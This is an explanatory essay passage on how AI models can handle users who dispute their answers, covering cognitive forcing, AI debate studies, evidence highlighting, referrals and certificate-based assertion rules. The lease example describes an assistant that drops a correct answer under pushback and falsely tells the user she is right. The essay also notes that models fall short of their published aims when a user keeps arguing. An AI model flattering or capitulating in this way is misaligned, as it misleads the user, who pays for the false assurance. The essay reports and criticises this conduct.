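Asking Marta whether she is certain fails this test. On the earlier figures, the assistant has a 69% chance of being right about her notice period. Suppose she would say she was certain in 95% of cases where her memory was right and 90% of cases where it was wrong. Her "yes" then lowers the assistant's chance only to about 68%. Suppose instead that she reads out the notice clause, which she would misread one time in fifty. The chance then rises to about 99% if what she reads supports the assistant, or falls to about 4% if it supports her. For answers with too many parts to check at once, the interactive-proof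 protocol described earlier chooses the small checks at random.

Some designs make the user think before she accepts an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, argued that this approach, called "cognitive forcing", can reduce overreliance. In one version, the user has to commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. In a later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Prompts about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought "what if" prompts were more helpful, so a company that relied on users' opinions to choose between the two would have picked the less effective one.

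These prompts return some of the work to the user, so an assistant should save them for cases where the user's own thinking can help. Marta might have found her mistake if the assistant had asked when she signed the lease she was remembering. Walt, however, cannot work out just by thinking that combining ibuprofen with blood thinners causes bleeding.

### The case for the other side

A user who hears only the assistant's case has to think of the objections herself. Designers can have a second model raise them instead. The idea comes from research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them.

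*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested such debates on ten little-known technologies, with 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the technology. After reading a debate, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, the share barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

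The comparison makes debate look a little better than it is. The single adviser argued for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, so the judge could learn nothing from which side it took. An ordinary assistant argues for the answer it has settled on, which is usually correct. Also, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

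Debate may be less likely than a single adviser to lead people away from a right answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged claims about it and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

In earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Models are also unreliable judges. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company can't assume that one model will safely judge a debate between two others on the user's behalf.

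The assistant could instead show the evidence against its answer, without arguing for it. In *eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people decided whether each sentence of an answer was fit to cite. Some sentences conflicted with part of the source material. People caught 27.9% of these when they had only the documents, 23.4% when the screen also highlighted supporting passages in green, and 51.9% when it highlighted contradicting passages in red as well. Seeing only supporting passages may make people think they have seen everything relevant, though the drop from 27.9% to 23.4% was too small to establish that. Human annotators chose the highlights, so an assistant that picks its own would probably help less.

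In an everyday dispute, an assistant can often give the best case for the other side in one sentence. Nadia's assistant could say that an older version of the appeal rules counted the days from the letter's arrival, which is the best case for Monday and explains why the clerk believed it. But an assistant shouldn't invent another side where there isn't one. Colin would enjoy a well-argued case that the Moon landings were staged, but it might persuade somebody else.

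### Sending the question to a person

An assistant can also refer the user to someone with the training or authority to settle the matter. Assistants often do this already when users challenge health advice, but just saying "ask your doctor" leaves nearly all the work to the user, who has to find the person and work out what to ask. The medical second-opinion rule also depends on having a colleague nearby to consult, and the user has none.

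An assistant can make a referral better by doing some of the user's work. If Walt doesn't accept the warning about ibuprofen, the assistant can suggest a pharmacist, write out the question with the names and doses of both medicines, and tell him not to take the ibuprofen until he has asked. It should also say that it is referring him because the risk is serious, so that he doesn't think it is backing down from the warning.

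### Parrots and certificates

Two proposals would build the burden of proof into the system. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a child who asks ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT supplied a plan without asking how old the child was or why they wanted the phone. The paper proposes "reasonable parrots" instead, which make relevant arguments, give evidence for their claims and keep the conversation open. It divides argumentative moves from pragma-dialectics among four characters. A Socratic parrot questions starting points, a Cynical one rebuts, an Eclectic one offers alternatives and an Aristotelian one points out fallacies. In the version run on Claude 3.7, the Aristotelian parrot identifies an appeal to popularity when the child says that all their friends have new phones.

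Much of what the parrots do makes work for the user, although the demand for evidence makes work for the assistant. The child asked for help and claimed hardly anything, but was soon defending a position against several critics. The Socratic question is more useful in a real dispute, because "What makes you think it's one month?" might have reminded Marta which lease she had in mind. Musi and colleagues offer sample dialogues rather than a trial, so nobody knows yet whether the parrots improve anyone's reasoning. They also say the design doesn't depend on up-to-date facts, which is a serious gap if the dispute is about a fact.

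*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects such as health, liberty and legal status. A system may answer yes or no only if it can present a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and say what is missing. This "Brouwerian assertibility constraint" adapts a standard from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that to assert that something exists, one must be able to produce it, and that to deny it, one must show that its existence would lead to a contradiction. Brouwer would not even assert that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in pi until someone proved one or the other.

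Jülich imagines citizens asking a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange for favourable terms. At first the records put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, and nobody has established an exchange, so the answer is "Undetermined". Then a congressional committee finds that payments bought the terms, and new records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may now say yes. A citizen who accepts all this can still ask who chose $500,000 and why, and the institution that set the figure has to defend it.

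Saying no is harder because the chatbot would need grounds that rule out every way the secretary could have met the standard. Failing to find a bribe is not enough. ChatGPT broke this rule when it denied Maduro's capture. Jülich also proves that a system that always gave a certified yes or no would amount to a method for settling every question in its scope. Where no such method exists, the system must sometimes say "Undetermined", or else give verdicts without grounds, treat missing proof as disproof, or drop the hard questions from its scope.

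The constraint assigns the duty to produce evidence to the right party, but it has drawbacks, several of which Jülich acknowledges. A benefits office may have to decide a claim by a legal deadline while the system still returns "Undetermined", so it needs a rule for such cases, such as passing the claim to a person. People whose circumstances are badly recorded may get "Undetermined" more often. Most users won't read a certificate, but certificates can still protect them if a few people do. If one reader in ten checks, about a hundred of every thousand people shown an error will check it, and a company that acts on complaints can correct it for everyone. That doesn't help with Marta's lease, because it concerns only her.

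### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says the model shouldn't flatter users or agree with them for the sake of it, and the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies, and that being deliberately vague to avoid controversy is a failure of honesty.

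The two documents give similar guidance on deferring to the user. Both let the model object to a plan that looks mistaken, and both leave the final decision to the user. That is the right distinction for Marta, who is entitled to decide what she sends but not what the terms of her lease are. OpenAI's ranking makes "two months, though I haven't seen your copy" the second-best answer, but it is the best available to an assistant that hasn't seen the lease.

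These are aims, and both companies' models sometimes fall short of them, as Tang and colleagues found when a simulated user kept arguing.

### Marta's lease, handled badly and well

Suppose the assistant handles the dispute badly. It tells Marta that her notice period is two months but gives no source. When she objects, it repeats that two months is standard. When she objects again, more sharply, it apologises, tells her she is absolutely right, and writes the letter with a date one month away, adding at the bottom that she should consult a professional. Marta takes the apology as confirmation and sends the letter. A week later, the agency checks its copy of the lease, which requires two months' notice, and she owes a month's rent.

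An assistant that refused to write the letter and kept repeating itself would have been right about the lease but given her no better reason to believe it.

Now suppose the assistant handles the dispute well. Its first answer quotes the two-month clause from the agency's standard agreement, links to it, and adds that her signed copy could differ. When she objects, it says the signed copy would settle the question and asks her to photograph the first page and the page about notice, rather than apologising or repeating itself. While she gets the copy, the assistant drafts the letter with the date left blank and checks whether local law overrides such clauses. It finds the two-month clause in her photograph and asks her to confirm the address on the first page. The address is her present flat, and she realises she had been thinking of the last one. The assistant asks whether the landlord has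 agreed to any change since she signed. She says no, and it fills in the date.

| Piece of checking | Handled badly | Handled well |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the agency's standard agreement | Assistant, without showing it | Assistant, with the clause quoted |
| Finding the signed lease | The agency, too late | Marta |
| Reading the notice clause | The agency, too late | Assistant, from her photograph |
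| Confirming that the lease is for this flat | Nobody in time | Marta |
| Asking about later changes | Nobody | Assistant asks, Marta answers |
| Looking up local law | Nobody | Assistant |
| Deciding what to send | Marta, on a false assurance | Marta |

The assistant can follow these steps without knowing who is right. If the landlord had changed the clause to one month, the photograph would have shown that Marta was right, and the assistant would have corrected itself. If she refuses to look, it can write the letter she wants without dropping its answer, by saying above the letter that it still expects the lease to require two months and that she may owe the extra rent.

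### What the measures cost

These steps take up users' time and make answers longer. In the experiment with Theta, people who got links but no explanation spent about 11 seconds longer than people who got a bare answer on questions Theta got right, and 30 seconds longer on questions it got wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* showed how easily people miss a correction inside a long reply. If the assistant thinks the user is wrong, it should say so in its first sentence, then quote one passage and link to the rest.

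If an assistant hedged and listed objections whenever someone asked for the capital of Australia, people would soon learn to skip whatever it added. It can keep the first answer short, give its source if the user doubts it, and search if the user contradicts it. It can save opposing arguments and referrals for disputes where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Some users will exploit an assistant that concedes easily. A passenger might tell an airline's assistant that someone on the phone had promised him a refund. If the assistant presumes that every first-hand report is true and pays the refund, the airline will get many more such claims. If it says that an email from the airline would change its answer, the passenger learns what to forge, and models without search often accept a forged report as readily as a genuine one. The assistant has access to the airline's own records, which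 the passenger can't alter, so it should look for the promise there. An assistant can be much more trusting with Marta, because she would pay the extra month's rent herself if she misled it about her lease.
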